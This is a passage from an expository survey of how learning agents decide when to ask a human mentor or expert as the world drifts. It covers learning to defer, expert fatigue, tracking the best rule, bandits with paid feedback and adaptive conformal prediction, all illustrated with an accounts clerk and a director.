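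The query rate therefore cannot fall below Δ/e, and for a fixed tolerance e this minimum quadruples when the drift quadruples. A learner that wants the smallest error it can maintain, about √(dΔ), must ask at a rate of at least √(Δ/d). For d = 4 this floor is 0.05% of steps, while Theorem 3 allows 9%. Most of the gap comes from the number of answers needed to learn a rule, since the floor assumes that one is enough. If the drift falls to zero, so does the floor.

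A clerk who asks before acting can always follow the director's rule by asking about every invoice in the strip of amounts where the cut-off might now lie. The strip widens by two pence per invoice, and each answer about an invoice inside it narrows it by about a third on average. In a rough calculation that again goes beyond the paper, the widening and narrowing balance when the strip covers a share √(6Δ) of the range, which is about £24. The clerk then keeps asking about one invoice in 400 indefinitely.

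This clerk is safe only while the cut-off drifts within its limit. Suppose a new director suddenly moves the cut-off from £5,000 to £2,000. The clerk keeps paying £3,000 invoices without asking, because £3,000 is far outside the strip. The director now answers "hold" to every question inside the strip, so the clerk infers that the cut-off is falling by a penny per invoice. The clerk needs 300,000 invoices to reach £2,000 and will by then have paid about 45,000 that the director would have held. The batch learner of Theorem 3 recovers much sooner because it forgets everything at the end of each batch, although this means it also asks questions to relearn a rule that has barely moved. Hanneke and colleagues calculate that each sudden jump adds on the order of √(d/Δ) mistakes, or about 2,000 for d = 4.

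How much the agent must ask also depends on the class of possible rules. For general classes, the query rate in Theorem 4 is multiplied by a *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how large a region is in dispute among rules that are nearly the same. The coefficient is small for cut-offs, because two similar cut-offs differ only in the strip between them. Suppose instead that the company has 10,000 equally busy suppliers, and the director blocks one at a time, occasionally switching to another. Any two such rules agree on at least 99.98% of invoices, yet any supplier could be the blocked one. A clerk who never asks is right on 99.99% of invoices, but one who must never pay the blocked supplier has to ask about nearly all of them.

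### An expert whose skill changes

In the theory so far, the mentor's latest answer is always right. Research on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. A system trains on past cases to decide whether to answer each new one or hand it to an expert, who may be a person or another model. It hands the case over when the expert is more likely to be right than the system is. It can judge this because it finds out the right answer for at least some cases. In the accounts office, this happens when a bank reports a fraud. An agent that learns only from its mentor's answers, like Plaut and colleagues' agent, has no such way to check them.

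Most of this work treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites evidence that it can change. Alshabibi and colleagues found that the share of healthy mammograms 197 radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a public set of image labels who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

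They trained two kinds of system to handle this. One has a separate rule for deferring at each position in the working session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from case to case and takes as an input whether the expert was right the last time the system checked. The baseline was an ordinary system that did not account for time.

In the first test, the systems sorted photographs into ten categories in sessions of 50. The simulated experts' accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the baseline was right on 90.4% of images and the recurrent system on 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 points. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers instead, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest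 gain.

A second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The chance that the system scored a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the tiredness so that the methods would differ, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real hospitals. In a third test, on abusive tweets, the recurrent system gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

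Both new systems passed more cases to the expert while the expert was sharp and fewer as the expert tired. The share of cases they hand over therefore rises and falls with the expert's day and has no reason to decay over time. Most of the improvement came from learning this daily pattern. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert had been right, the recurrent system lost at most 0.36 points, so a system that has learned a predictable pattern of tiredness needs few checks. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, and it was worth up to 0.58 points when the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

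An irregular decline is harder, because the system learns about the expert only by handing cases over. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't notice when the expert recovers. If the clerk stops consulting the director during a bad month, the clerk won't find out when the director's judgment improves.

### Questions that tire the expert

Sometimes answering questions makes a mentor less accurate. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already handed over in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Cases the system handles alone cause no fatigue, and the expert starts each session fresh.

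Fatigue can have a large effect. In one of the paper's tests, sessions had 200 images from 100 categories, and the model alone was right 65% of the time. With mid-range fatigue settings for that test, the paper's formula puts the expert's accuracy at a peak of 90% after about a dozen images, 68% after 75 and 45% after 150. An expert who takes all 200 images averages about 62%, which is worse than the model. If the expert takes the first 78 and the model takes the rest, the pair averages about 72%, even without choosing which images to hand over. After those 78, the expert is less accurate than the model is on average, so handing over an image helps only if the model is even less likely than the tired expert to get it right.

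Each question therefore makes later ones less useful, and a system that looks only at the present case will use the expert's best hour on cases it could almost have settled alone. Zhang and colleagues' system plans over the whole session, taking into account the workload so far and keeping the number of cases it hands over within limits set by the designer. In their comparisons, it was more accurate than four existing methods on every data set and at every share of cases handed over. The expert was again simulated, with fatigue curves taken from the psychological literature and errors that don't depend on how hard an image is.

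### Experts who come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works, as the set of available experts changes. At each step it sees a case and the available experts, then either answers or picks an expert. It finds out only whether the choice it made was right. To keep learning about the alternatives, it takes a random action with a probability that starts at one half and later falls as t^(−1/3). Over T steps, its regret against the best fixed strategy is of order T^(2/3), so its average shortfall per step tends to zero.

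The fixed strategy in this benchmark may depend on the date and on who is available, so the theorem permits experts whose reliability drifts. But it assumes that one fixed linear rule is as good at every step as the best linear rule for that step, at least for the smoother loss that the algorithm minimises. An expert who improves on a schedule can satisfy this assumption if the case description includes the date, but one who improves without warning generally won't.

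The system explores at random less often over time, so it takes longer and longer to notice that an expert it had written off has become the best one. With four possible answers and three experts, it chooses among seven actions. At step one million it acts at random 1% of the time, so it tries any given expert by chance about once in 700 steps. At step one billion it does so about once in 7,000. A decaying exploration rate suits a world with less and less to find out, but here the experts can change.

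Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the others, and the experts gradually swapped specialities during the run. The system mostly sent articles to an expert who was currently good at them, and its accuracy rose during the swap. Its rate of random actions decayed less than in the theorem's long run and was still about 3% at the end. It also used a different update rule from the one the theorem covers.

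Besides making random checks, a system can use information from other sources to learn about an expert it has stopped consulting. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts a quantity such as temperature. At each step it either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's, and it always receives the true value afterwards. It starts with an archive of every expert's forecasts and the true values, from which it learns a model with a hidden state that all the experts share, a private state for each, and a hidden regime that can switch suddenly. If two experts were wrong together in past heatwaves, one poor forecast from the first lowers the system's estimate of the second's accuracy, even if the second is unavailable.

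The router then picks the option with the lowest expected loss, including the fee, and never experiments. Its regret is of order √T against a comparator that has the same information and may change its choice at every step. This is closer to dynamic regret than to Dang and colleagues' benchmark. The proof assumes that the model is accurate or nearly so, and that either the archive or the true values show how the experts' errors compare. Any change that happens privately to one expert and leaves no trace in the true values adds a separate error term to the bound. If such changes never stop, that term grows with T and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret vanishes.

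The experiments compared the system with eight other routers on three weather data sets, each with four forecasting models as experts. On the Delhi data, with a fee of 0.22, the system consulted an expert on 8 of 472 steps, and its average loss including fees was 0.954, against 0.966 for the best baseline. On the data from Jena, Germany, with no fee, it consulted an expert at every step, and its loss was 2.502 against 2.768. The gain there came from choosing the right expert. When the researchers raised the fee on the Jena data, the system consulted on 61% of steps at a fee of 0.8 and on none at 6.4. It had the lowest loss at every fee except the highest, where it tied with the best baselines.

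In another test, the researchers temporarily removed three of the experts. On the Jena data, a system that kept its updated beliefs about the absent experts had a loss of 2.906, compared with 2.915 for one that reset those beliefs and 3.089 for the best baseline. Remembering absent experts helped only slightly overall, mainly just after they returned.

### Correcting an expert instead of dropping one

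An expert who is often wrong may still be worth asking if the errors are predictable. If the director's quick estimates of early payment are always £20 too high, the clerk can make them accurate by subtracting £20. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) build a system that learns such corrections while it decides whose answers to buy. Before buying an answer, the system fixes a formula for adjusting it, based on how far the answer differs from the system's own forecast. It blends two versions of the formula, one based on that expert's record and one on all the experts' records, with more weight on the version that has worked better.

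Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert looks bad. If the system then stops asking, it gets no more examples from that expert, so the correction never improves and the expert keeps looking bad. This is the same problem as the unnoticed recovery, except that here the fault lies with the system. To avoid it, the system adds an uncertainty bonus to the expected value of each question. The theory sets the bonus's weight high enough to allow for corrections the system is still learning. Under the paper's assumptions, the system's regret is of order √T log T relative to an ideal system given the best permitted correction in advance.

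On simulated data and on weather data from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi, the system had a lower average loss than seven routers that use answers without correcting them. Its advantage over the best of them ranged from under 2% in Delhi to 7% in Jena. Almost all of this advantage came from the correction. When the researchers added the same correction to a standard router, that router matched the system on three of the four data sets.

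The researchers also varied the fee on the Jena data and retuned every method for each fee. The table compares the system with SharedLinUCB, a standard router that accepts answers as given. A system that never asks has an average loss of about 4.18.

| Fee per question | Questions, with correction | Questions, without | Loss including fees, with correction | Loss including fees, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
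| 0.17 | 96% of steps | 22% | 3.71 | 4.02 |
| 0.51 | 79% | 14% | 3.98 | 4.20 |
| 0.85 | 10% | 6% | 4.02 | 4.18 |
| 1.28 | 8% | 5% | 4.08 | 4.24 |
| 2.13 | 2% | 0.7% | 4.12 | 4.20 |
| 8.52 | 0.1% | 0% | 4.17 | 4.18 |

At the lowest fee, the system with correction asks more than four times as often as the system without it, because each answer is worth more to it. At three of the six fees, the system without correction does worse than if it had never asked. The experts' forecasts contain information that the system's own forecasts lack even with more experience, so asking can stay worthwhile at nearly every step when the fee is low. In this setting, the query rate depends mostly on the fee and on how much better the corrected answer is, and there is no reason to expect it to decay unless the system's own forecasts catch up.

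The regret bound assumes that the best correction for each expert follows one fixed formula. Montreuil and colleagues also show that when the formula fits only approximately, the bound gains terms that grow in proportion to T. A director whose estimates are always £20 too high satisfies the assumption. If the excess changes from week to week for reasons the clerk cannot see, the clerk must keep buying estimates and comparing them with the truth to know how much to subtract.

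## Choosing among options whose value changes when feedback must be paid for

An agent often has to choose among options whose values change, and it learns how good they are only when it pays for feedback. Suppose the clerk has 16 rules of thumb for spotting forged invoices, such as holding any invoice with new bank details. No rule is always right, and the best one changes when forgers change their methods. After dealing with an invoice, the clerk can ask the director to investigate whether it was genuine. Each investigation lets the clerk score all 16 rules, because the clerk knows which decision each rule would have led to.

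If the best rule never changed, a few investigations would be enough. Plaut and colleagues prove a general result about such problems as the first step towards their later theorems. Take any learner that normally sees the right answer at every step, and let R(k) be a bound on its regret over k steps. Now toss a biased coin at each step, show the learner the answer with probability k/T, and have it ignore all other steps. As long as R is a concave function, meaning that it never grows faster as k increases, regret over all T steps is at most

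(T/k) × R(k).

This works because the coin flips don't depend on the invoices. The sampled steps are a fair sample of the run, so on average they contain a fraction k/T of the total regret.

A standard way to choose among N rules is to give each one a weight, shrink the weight whenever the rule is wrong, and follow a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. The regret over k steps is at most √(k ln N/2), so if the clerk asks about only k sampled steps, the average regret per step is at most √(ln N/(2k)). For 16 rules, this bound falls to 0.1 after 139 questions, which means at most ten more mistakes per hundred invoices than the best rule makes. The clerk needs 139 questions whether the run lasts ten thousand steps or ten billion, so the query rate falls as the run gets longer.

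### Keeping every rule in play

The standard method reacts slowly if the best rule changes. Suppose each mistake multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−0.1). Over 1,000 investigated invoices, rule A is never wrong and rule B is wrong half the time, so B's weight falls to e^(−50) of A's. If the forgers then change their methods so that A is wrong half the time and B is always right, it takes another 1,000 investigated invoices for B's weight to equal A's.

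The *fixed-share* algorithm from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) prevents this. After each update, it takes a fraction α of every rule's weight, pools these amounts, and divides them equally among all the rules. With two rules and α = 0.001, B's share never falls below 0.0005, so B catches up after at most about 150 investigated invoices. The algorithm still stores only one weight per rule.

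The natural benchmark for fixed share is the best sequence of rules that switches at most k times, which makes its shortfall a tracking regret. For some measures of loss, such as squared error, Herbster and Warmuth prove that tracking regret is at most of the order of

k ln N + k ln(T/k).

The first term comes from not knowing which rule is best after each switch, and the second comes from not knowing when the switches happen. With 16 rules, a million steps and 100 switches, there are more than 10⁵⁶⁰ possible sequences, and the algorithm does nearly as well as the best of them while storing only 16 numbers. When no single loss can exceed 1, Herbster and Warmuth also give an algorithm whose bound uses the total loss of the best sequence in place of T, so the bound no longer depends directly on the length of the run.

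The clerk is simply right or wrong about each invoice, and for losses like that the regret is larger. With the best settings, fixed share's tracking regret is at most

√(T/2 × [(k + 1) ln N + k(1 + ln(T/k))]),

and no algorithm can improve on its order in general. In the example, this is about 2.5 extra mistakes per hundred invoices, even for a clerk who has every invoice investigated. If switches keep coming at the same rate, the average never falls below that level, however long the run.

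### How many questions each switch requires

Plaut and colleagues state their sampling theorem for comparisons with one fixed policy. The argument also works for sequences that switch, since the sampled steps contain no more switches than the full run. Combining it with fixed share gives a query rate, a calculation that is in neither paper. Let s be the number of switches per step, q the query rate and e the average regret the clerk will accept. In a long run,

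q = s × [ln N + 1 + ln(q/s)] / (2e²).

With 16 rules, one switch every 10,000 steps and e = 0.1, q is about 5%.

Dividing both sides by s shows that the number of questions per switch, q/s, depends only on N and e. Here it is about 500.

| Accepted average regret, e | Questions per switch | Query rate, one switch per 10,000 steps | Query rate, one switch per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 105 | 1% | 0.1% |
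| 0.1 | 500 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 2,300 | 23% | 2.3% |

The fixed world required 139 questions in total, while the changing world requires 500 per switch. The query rate therefore levels off if switches arrive at a steady rate, and decays if they become rarer. The number of rules matters much less. Going from 16 rules to 1,000 raises the requirement to about 725 questions per switch. For squared error and similar losses, the number of questions grows as 1/e instead of 1/e², and the same calculation gives about 80 per switch at e = 0.1, times a constant that depends on the loss.

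These rates allow for rules that are nearly equal in quality, which take many observations to tell apart. Suppose instead that the best rule is always right and the others are wrong half the time. A clerk who asks at regular intervals loses about half an invoice per step from each switch until the next question. Even if one answer identified the new best rule, the clerk would have to ask about once every 4,000 steps to keep average regret at 0.1. The required rate is between this minimum and 5%, depending on how much better the best rule is than the others.

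The sampled questions keep the average loss low but don't protect against a mistake on any particular invoice. If one forged invoice could ruin the company, the clerk needs a second safeguard, such as the distance test in Plaut and colleagues' full agent.

### Learning only about the option taken

An investigation scored all 16 rules, but many kinds of feedback cover only the option the agent took. As an example of a bandit problem with paid feedback, suppose the clerk pays each bill through one of two payment services. Each payment earns a score between 0 and 1 for how quickly and cheaply it arrives. The company benefits from a good payment whether or not the clerk sees its score. To see the score, the clerk must buy a report on that payment, which includes no information about the other service.

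In *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Li (2025) analyse this problem for K options, T steps, a variation budget V_T, and at most B paid observations. If the services never changed, a result they cite from Efroni and colleagues would give an average regret of order √(K/B). With two services, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would then take about 200 reports, however long the run.

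An agent choosing among services that change needs a steady supply of reports. When feedback is free, the best possible dynamic regret is of order (K × V_T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), a result Li and Li credit to Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014). The exponents come from the same trade-off the clerk faced when deciding how many past answers about a drifting cut-off to trust. An agent that starts afresh every m steps loses about √(K/m) per step while learning which option is best, and up to vm per step because the values drift by v each step. The two losses balance at m = (K/v²)^(1/3), where each is (Kv)^(1/3). For two services and a drift of 0.00001 per step, the agent should restart about every 2,700 steps, and each loss is then about 0.027 per step.

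If the agent sees the reward on only a share q of steps, it has qm observations to learn from instead of m, and the loss per step becomes

(Kv/q)^(1/3).

Li and Li prove upper and lower bounds on the regret over a whole run that match up to constants and logarithms. Both bounds are of order (K × V_T)^(1/3) × T/B^(1/3).

### The rate that steady drift demands

Solving for q gives the query rate needed to keep average regret at e:

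q = Kv/e³.

Counting observations gives the same formula. An agent needs roughly K/e² observations to tell which of K options is best when the best one leads by about e. Drift of v per step can erase that lead in about e/v steps, and then the agent has to identify the best option again.

| Accepted average regret, e | Reports needed to find the best service | Steps before drift can change the answer | Query rate |
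|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 800 | 5,000 | 16% |

These figures are for two services and a drift of 0.00001 per step. Halving the accepted regret e raises the rate eightfold, because the agent must detect smaller differences, which also change sooner. For switches, halving e only about quadrupled the rate. The two results agree because a drift of v can reverse a lead of size e about v/e times per step, and substituting s = v/e into s/e² gives v/e³. The number of options also matters more here, since each report covers only one of them. With 16 services instead of two, the rate at e = 0.1 rises from 2% to 16%.

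The formula shows how the rate scales, but the proofs do not establish the percentages. At the example's query rate of 2%, Li and Li's explicit upper bound on average regret is about 0.77, and their lower bound is about 0.001. The estimate of 0.1 lies between them, as does nearly every possible result. The lower bound implies that the rate must stay above zero only when the accepted regret is below about 1%. Even then, the hardest case for the agent involves abrupt changes rather than smooth drift. In the proof, the rewards stay constant for a long stretch, then a different option becomes slightly better than the rest, and the agent can't get enough reports to find it before the next change.

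### Spending a fixed budget

Li and Li give two algorithms. The simpler one, Rexp3B, requires V_T in advance. It divides the run into batches and buys reports only at the start of each, while running EXP3, a standard bandit method that favours options with good results but keeps trying the others. For the rest of the batch it buys nothing and picks the options in the same proportions as in the paid phase. It then discards what it has learned and starts the next batch. In a run of a million steps with the drift above and a budget of 20,000 reports, a batch lasts about 8,850 steps, of which the first 177 or so are paid. If EXP3 used the first service for 118 of those steps, the clerk would send about two thirds of the remaining 8,673 to it.

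The main algorithm, HyQue, doesn't need V_T. It runs in blocks of increasing length, and inside each block it runs several copies of UCB1 on different time scales. UCB1 is a bandit method that adds a bonus to options with few observations. Short copies start at random moments and interrupt longer ones, and every copy begins with paid observations, so the short copies can detect abrupt changes and the long ones gradual changes. HyQue restarts if rewards exceed what its estimates allowed, or if its optimistic estimates stay too far above the rewards it receives. If it has made far fewer paid observations than an even pace would require, it turns unpaid steps into paid ones.

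HyQue's guarantee holds only when V_T is at most √B/K and B grows faster than T^(3/4). Steady drift eventually breaks the first condition, after about 50 million steps in the example with a 2% query rate. The guarantee for endless steady drift therefore comes from Rexp3B, which must be given in advance the amount the world will change. Li and Li prove both guarantees but report no experiments.

Whether the query rate can decay depends on how fast V_T grows. If V_T is sublinear, the average drift V_T/T tends to zero, and so does the query rate needed for any fixed e. The agent's average regret and query rate can also tend to zero together. For example, if the agent sets B = √(T × V_T), its query rate is √(V_T/T) and its average regret is of order K^(1/3) × (V_T/T)^(1/6).

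Average regret can fall slowly. If V_T = 0.01√T, this choice of B gives a query rate of 0.3% and an average regret of about 0.18 after a million steps, ignoring constants. After ten billion steps, the rate is 0.03% and the regret is still about 0.09.

### The pessimist's blind spot

HyQue and EXP3 keep trying options that look inferior, but a pessimistic agent has no reason to do so. Suppose the clerk knows that a service's average score can move by at most 0.00001 per payment, and that a report reveals it exactly. Service A scores 0.5, and the clerk keeps buying reports on it. Service B scored 0.4 when the clerk last tried it. After n payments without a new report on B, its average could be anywhere between 0.4 − 0.00001n and 0.4 + 0.00001n. The pessimist looks only at the lower figure, which keeps falling while B goes untried, to 0.3 after 10,000 payments and 0.2 after 20,000.

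Meanwhile B may have been improving as fast as it can. In that case it overtakes A after 10,000 payments and reaches 0.9 after 50,000. If it then stays there, the pessimist loses 0.4 on every payment for the rest of the run. No report on A can reveal this, because A hasn't changed. The pessimist does consider the possibility that B has improved, but this doesn't affect its choice because it ranks options by their lowest possible values.

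An optimist looks at the upper figure, which reaches 0.5 after 10,000 payments. It then tries B and finds that the two services are now equal. If B had stayed at 0.4, the optimist would have lost 0.1 on that payment and had no reason to try B again for another 10,000, so checking would have lowered its average score by only 0.00001.

Neglecting B also makes the pessimist slower to leave A. If A starts to deteriorate after 30,000 payments, the pessimist notices because it buys reports on A. But by then its worst case for B is 0.1, so it keeps using A until A's score falls below 0.1, even though B's true score may be 0.7.

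A safe default makes the problem worse. Suppose the clerk can always leave a bill to a slow manual process that scores exactly 0.3, and that reports have become too expensive to buy. Service A's worst-case score falls to 0.3 after 20,000 payments, and the clerk switches to the manual process. The worst-case scores of both services keep falling after that, so the clerk never returns to either.

Asking a mentor helps only if the mentor knows about B. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks when the mentor's policy looks better than the worst case for the agent's own policy, so a mentor who has switched to B will eventually lead the agent to B. But if the mentor also uses A out of habit, the agent matches the mentor while both lose 0.4 per payment. The first guarantee for cautious agents still holds, but dynamic regret grows in proportion to T.

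Optimism is dangerous in other cases, since an optimist would eventually pay a known forger again. An agent could avoid both problems by using the best case to decide what to ask about and the worst case to decide what to do. The clerk would ask the director about B once B's best case reached 0.5, and start using B only once the answer had raised B's worst case above A's. Li and Li's model doesn't allow this, because an agent can buy information only about the option it has just used.

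### What it takes to notice an improvement

More accurate reports would not tell an agent when an option it has stopped observing changes. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates two reasons for trying an option. An agent needs repeated observations to average out noise, and it needs recent ones because the option may have changed. Removing the noise removes only the first reason. In Zhang's model, the agent sees the reward of every option it takes without paying for feedback, but learns nothing about the others.

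Zhang proves that when there is no noise and the total variation V_T is at least 1, the best possible dynamic regret with K options is of order √(K × V_T × T), provided this is less than T. For steady drift, that is √(Kv) per step, or about 0.0045 in the two-service example. With the greatest possible noise, the corresponding term is about 0.017. Ignoring constants, perfect observations therefore reduce the loss to roughly a quarter.

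Zhang's algorithm for the noise-free case tries every remaining option once at the start of each interval, then uses the best one until the interval ends. In the example, each interval lasts 317 steps and the loss is provably at most about 0.013 per step. Roughly half of that comes from trying the inferior service and half from drift within the interval.

An agent can safely ignore some options if it knows that total change is small. If no option's value can move by more than 0.1 over the whole run, an option that starts more than 0.2 below the best can never overtake it. Zhang's algorithm discards such options after checking them once. The pessimist would be right to neglect them, but the agent must know the limit on change in advance, because it never checks a discarded option again.

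When the agent doesn't know whether anything will change, it has to accept some loss in a stable world to protect itself in a changing one. Zhang examines a case where a familiar option always earns 0.5 and its rivals start out earning less. In the stable world this never changes, and in each of the others one rival starts to earn more than 0.5 at an unknown step. The agent tries a random rival with a small probability at each step until it finds the improved option, then uses that one for good.

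The table applies Zhang's formulas to a run of a million steps with one rival option, which yields 0.25 at first and would yield 0.75 if it improved.

| Share of steps spent trying the rival | Expected loss if nothing ever changes | Expected wait to notice an improvement | Worst expected loss if the rival improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | for ever | 250,000 |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 100,000 steps | about 25,000 |
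| 0.01% | 25 | 10,000 steps | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 1,000 steps | about 500 |

The pessimist's behaviour is in the first row. By giving up 250 in a world that turns out to be stable, the agent reduces its greatest possible loss from 250,000 to about 500. Zhang proves that no agent can improve much on this trade-off, even if it knows exactly how large the improvement in the rival would be. Trying the rival more than 0.1% of the time would not help, because the extra trials would lose more than earlier discovery would gain.

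With one rival, the best share of steps to spend trying it is 1/√T, which falls as runs get longer because only one improvement can ever happen. If improvements kept coming, one every 10,000 steps on average, balancing the same losses would suggest trying the rival on about √(1/10,000), or 1%, of steps indefinitely. This extension is a rough calculation, not one of Zhang's theorems.

Ordinary optimism doesn't solve the problem either. UCB1's bonus for an option depends on how many times the agent has tried it, not on how long ago. With a gap of 0.25 between the two options, UCB1 tries the inferior one about 440 times in the first million steps. By then it tries that option only about once every 31,000 steps, and by step ten million about once every 310,000. Zhang shows that any agent whose regret grows only logarithmically in a stable world has this problem, because it tries the inferior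 option too rarely to notice quickly if it improves. The optimist in the payment example avoided the problem because its uncertainty about B grew with time.

### When worst-case rates mislead

A variation budget includes every change, even those that don't affect the decision. Suppose both payment services slow down at the end of each month, their scores fall by 0.1 and then recover, and the clerk makes 1,000 payments a month. The drift averages 0.0002 per payment, and Kv/e³ gives a query rate of 40% at e = 0.1. But the same service is always better, so once the clerk has identified it, he needs no further reports. Counting only the changes in which service is better would give the right answer here, because there are none.

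The cube in the formula also depends on the feedback being noisy. If one report revealed a service's quality exactly, the clerk would need only one report on each service every e/v payments, for a rate of about Kv/e. At e = 0.1, that is 0.02% instead of 2%. Most real cases lie between these figures, so an agent designed for the worst case may ask up to a hundred times as often as it needs to.

In other cases the formula gives far too few questions, because a low average loss does not rule out a disaster. Trying an option to see whether it has improved is sensible when the worst outcome is a late payment, but not when the attempt could empty the company's account.

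A fixed budget can also be used at the wrong time. HyQue requests reports at a nearly even pace, whether or not anything is changing. A clerk using HyQue with 20,000 reports for a million payments would request about as many in a quiet year as in one when both services changed every week. Li and Li list the fixed budget as a limitation of their method and suggest adjusting it during the run.

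## Fixing the error rate and letting the number of questions vary

The last section worked out how many questions would keep the agent's loss within a chosen limit, which required knowing how fast the world changes. An agent can instead fix how often it may be wrong and ask as many questions as that takes. It becomes more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success. Its average error rate then stays near the target however the world changes, and it asks more questions when the world drifts.

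This approach builds on *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's guesses into a shortlist. Suppose the clerk's software scores how badly each of the eight cost codes fits an invoice, and the clerk records the scores that the right codes received in the past. The clerk finds the level that 95% of these scores fall below, and shortlists every code that scores below it on a new invoice. If the invoices are equally likely to arrive in any order, the shortlist contains the right code about 95% of the time. This holds even if the software is poor, because poor software produces longer lists. But if a new director books everything differently, the old scores are a bad guide, and the lists may miss the right code far more often.

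### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make the 95% adjustable. At step t, the clerk uses the level that a share 1 − a_t of the recorded scores stay below, so a smaller a_t gives a longer list. Let α be the target error rate, and let e_t be 1 if the list misses the right code and 0 if it contains it. The next setting is

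a_{t+1} = a_t + g(α − e_t),

where g is the step size. With α = 0.05 and g = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

Over T steps, the share of lists that miss differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g)/(gT).

This holds for any sequence of invoices, even one that an opponent chooses to mislead the clerk. If the setting a_t falls below 0, the list contains every code, so it can't miss and the setting rises. If a_t goes above 1, the list is empty, so it must miss and the setting falls. The setting therefore stays between −g and 1 + g. Over T steps it changes by g × (αT − the number of misses), so the number of misses must stay close to αT.

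Suppose the clerk starts with a₁ = 0.05 and handles 10,000 invoices. The bound is 0.955/50, or 0.019, so between 3.1% and 6.9% of the lists miss. The proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses. The setting starts at 0.05 and can't go below −0.005, so there can be at most 11 misses above the target of 500. The bound is as large as 0.019 because the lists could miss less often than the target.

Unlike the bounds on dynamic regret, this bound contains no variation budget. The clerk can always meet the target by making the lists longer, so change affects the length of the lists but not the bound.

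Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much share prices would swing, with a target of 90%. A version with a fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's success rate over any two-year stretch stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. They examined twelve shares and chose to plot four on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all twelve.

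### From a shortlist to a question

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model plans a robot's next step by choosing among several options. If only one option makes the shortlist, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a human. For example, it might ask when someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave without saying which bowl they mean.

Under this rule, drift makes the agent ask more questions. Suppose a new director's habits make the software's best guess wrong on 30% of invoices. On each of those invoices, the clerk either asks or gets a list containing only the wrong code, which counts as a miss. Misses can make up only about 5% of all invoices in the long run, so the clerk must ask on at least 25%. In general, the query rate is at least the error rate of the agent's best guess minus the target miss rate. This minimum falls to zero if the software learns the new director's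 habits, but the query rate levels off if the habits keep changing faster than the software can learn them.

Even when the software is perfect, the two-sided bound requires 5% of the lists to miss the right answer. Since the best guess is always right, those lists must be empty. The clerk asks whenever a list doesn't contain exactly one option, and so asks about one invoice in 20 forever, although nothing is changing. Always keeping the best guess on the list prevents this. The error rate may then fall below 5%, which does no harm.

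### Errors that nobody reports

The update requires the clerk to learn after every step whether the list left out the right code. The clerk finds out by asking the director, but may not after entering a code alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, point out that the cases a human reviews can differ statistically from later ones. The clerk asks about confusing invoices, so the answers show little about how often the clerk is wrong when confident. In the worst case, the clerk's confident guesses become wrong under a new director, but every list still contains one code, so the clerk never asks, sees no errors, and never changes the setting.

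Zhang, Luo and their co-authors correct for this by weighting past answers by how the system selected them. In tests on four data sets, their system needed 25–81% fewer human judgments than the alternatives. The system controls the risk at every step instead of on average, but it assumes that the human is always right and that all cases come from the same distribution, which would not hold under drift.

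Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, allow any sequence but require a known chance p_t of seeing the right answer at each step. Their agent predicts an interval of numbers, and its width depends on a setting q_t. When the agent sees the right answer, it applies

q_{t+1} = q_t + (g/p_t)(e_t − α),

and otherwise it leaves the setting alone. Dividing by p_t makes up for the steps the agent doesn't see. If it sees one answer in five, each counts five times.

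With a constant step size g and a largest possible score of B, the bound after T steps becomes (B + g/p)/(gT), where p is the smallest chance of seeing an answer. For B = 1, g = 0.005 and T = 10,000, this is 0.0201 if the agent sees every answer and 0.0205 if it sees one in five. The proof averages over which steps the agent happens to see, so the bound applies to the expected error rate, and a single run can do worse.

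Zhao and colleagues tried the update on Amazon's share price, revealing the price on only 10% of days and aiming for 90% coverage. With a medium step size, the intervals covered the price 90.3% of the time and had an average width of 47. A step size a tenth as large reduced the average width to 17 but lowered coverage to 87.6%. A step size ten times the medium one raised coverage to 93.7% but increased the average width to 425. Errors came in clusters, and with the medium step size the longest run of misses averaged 21 steps.

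### Robots whose teacher changes

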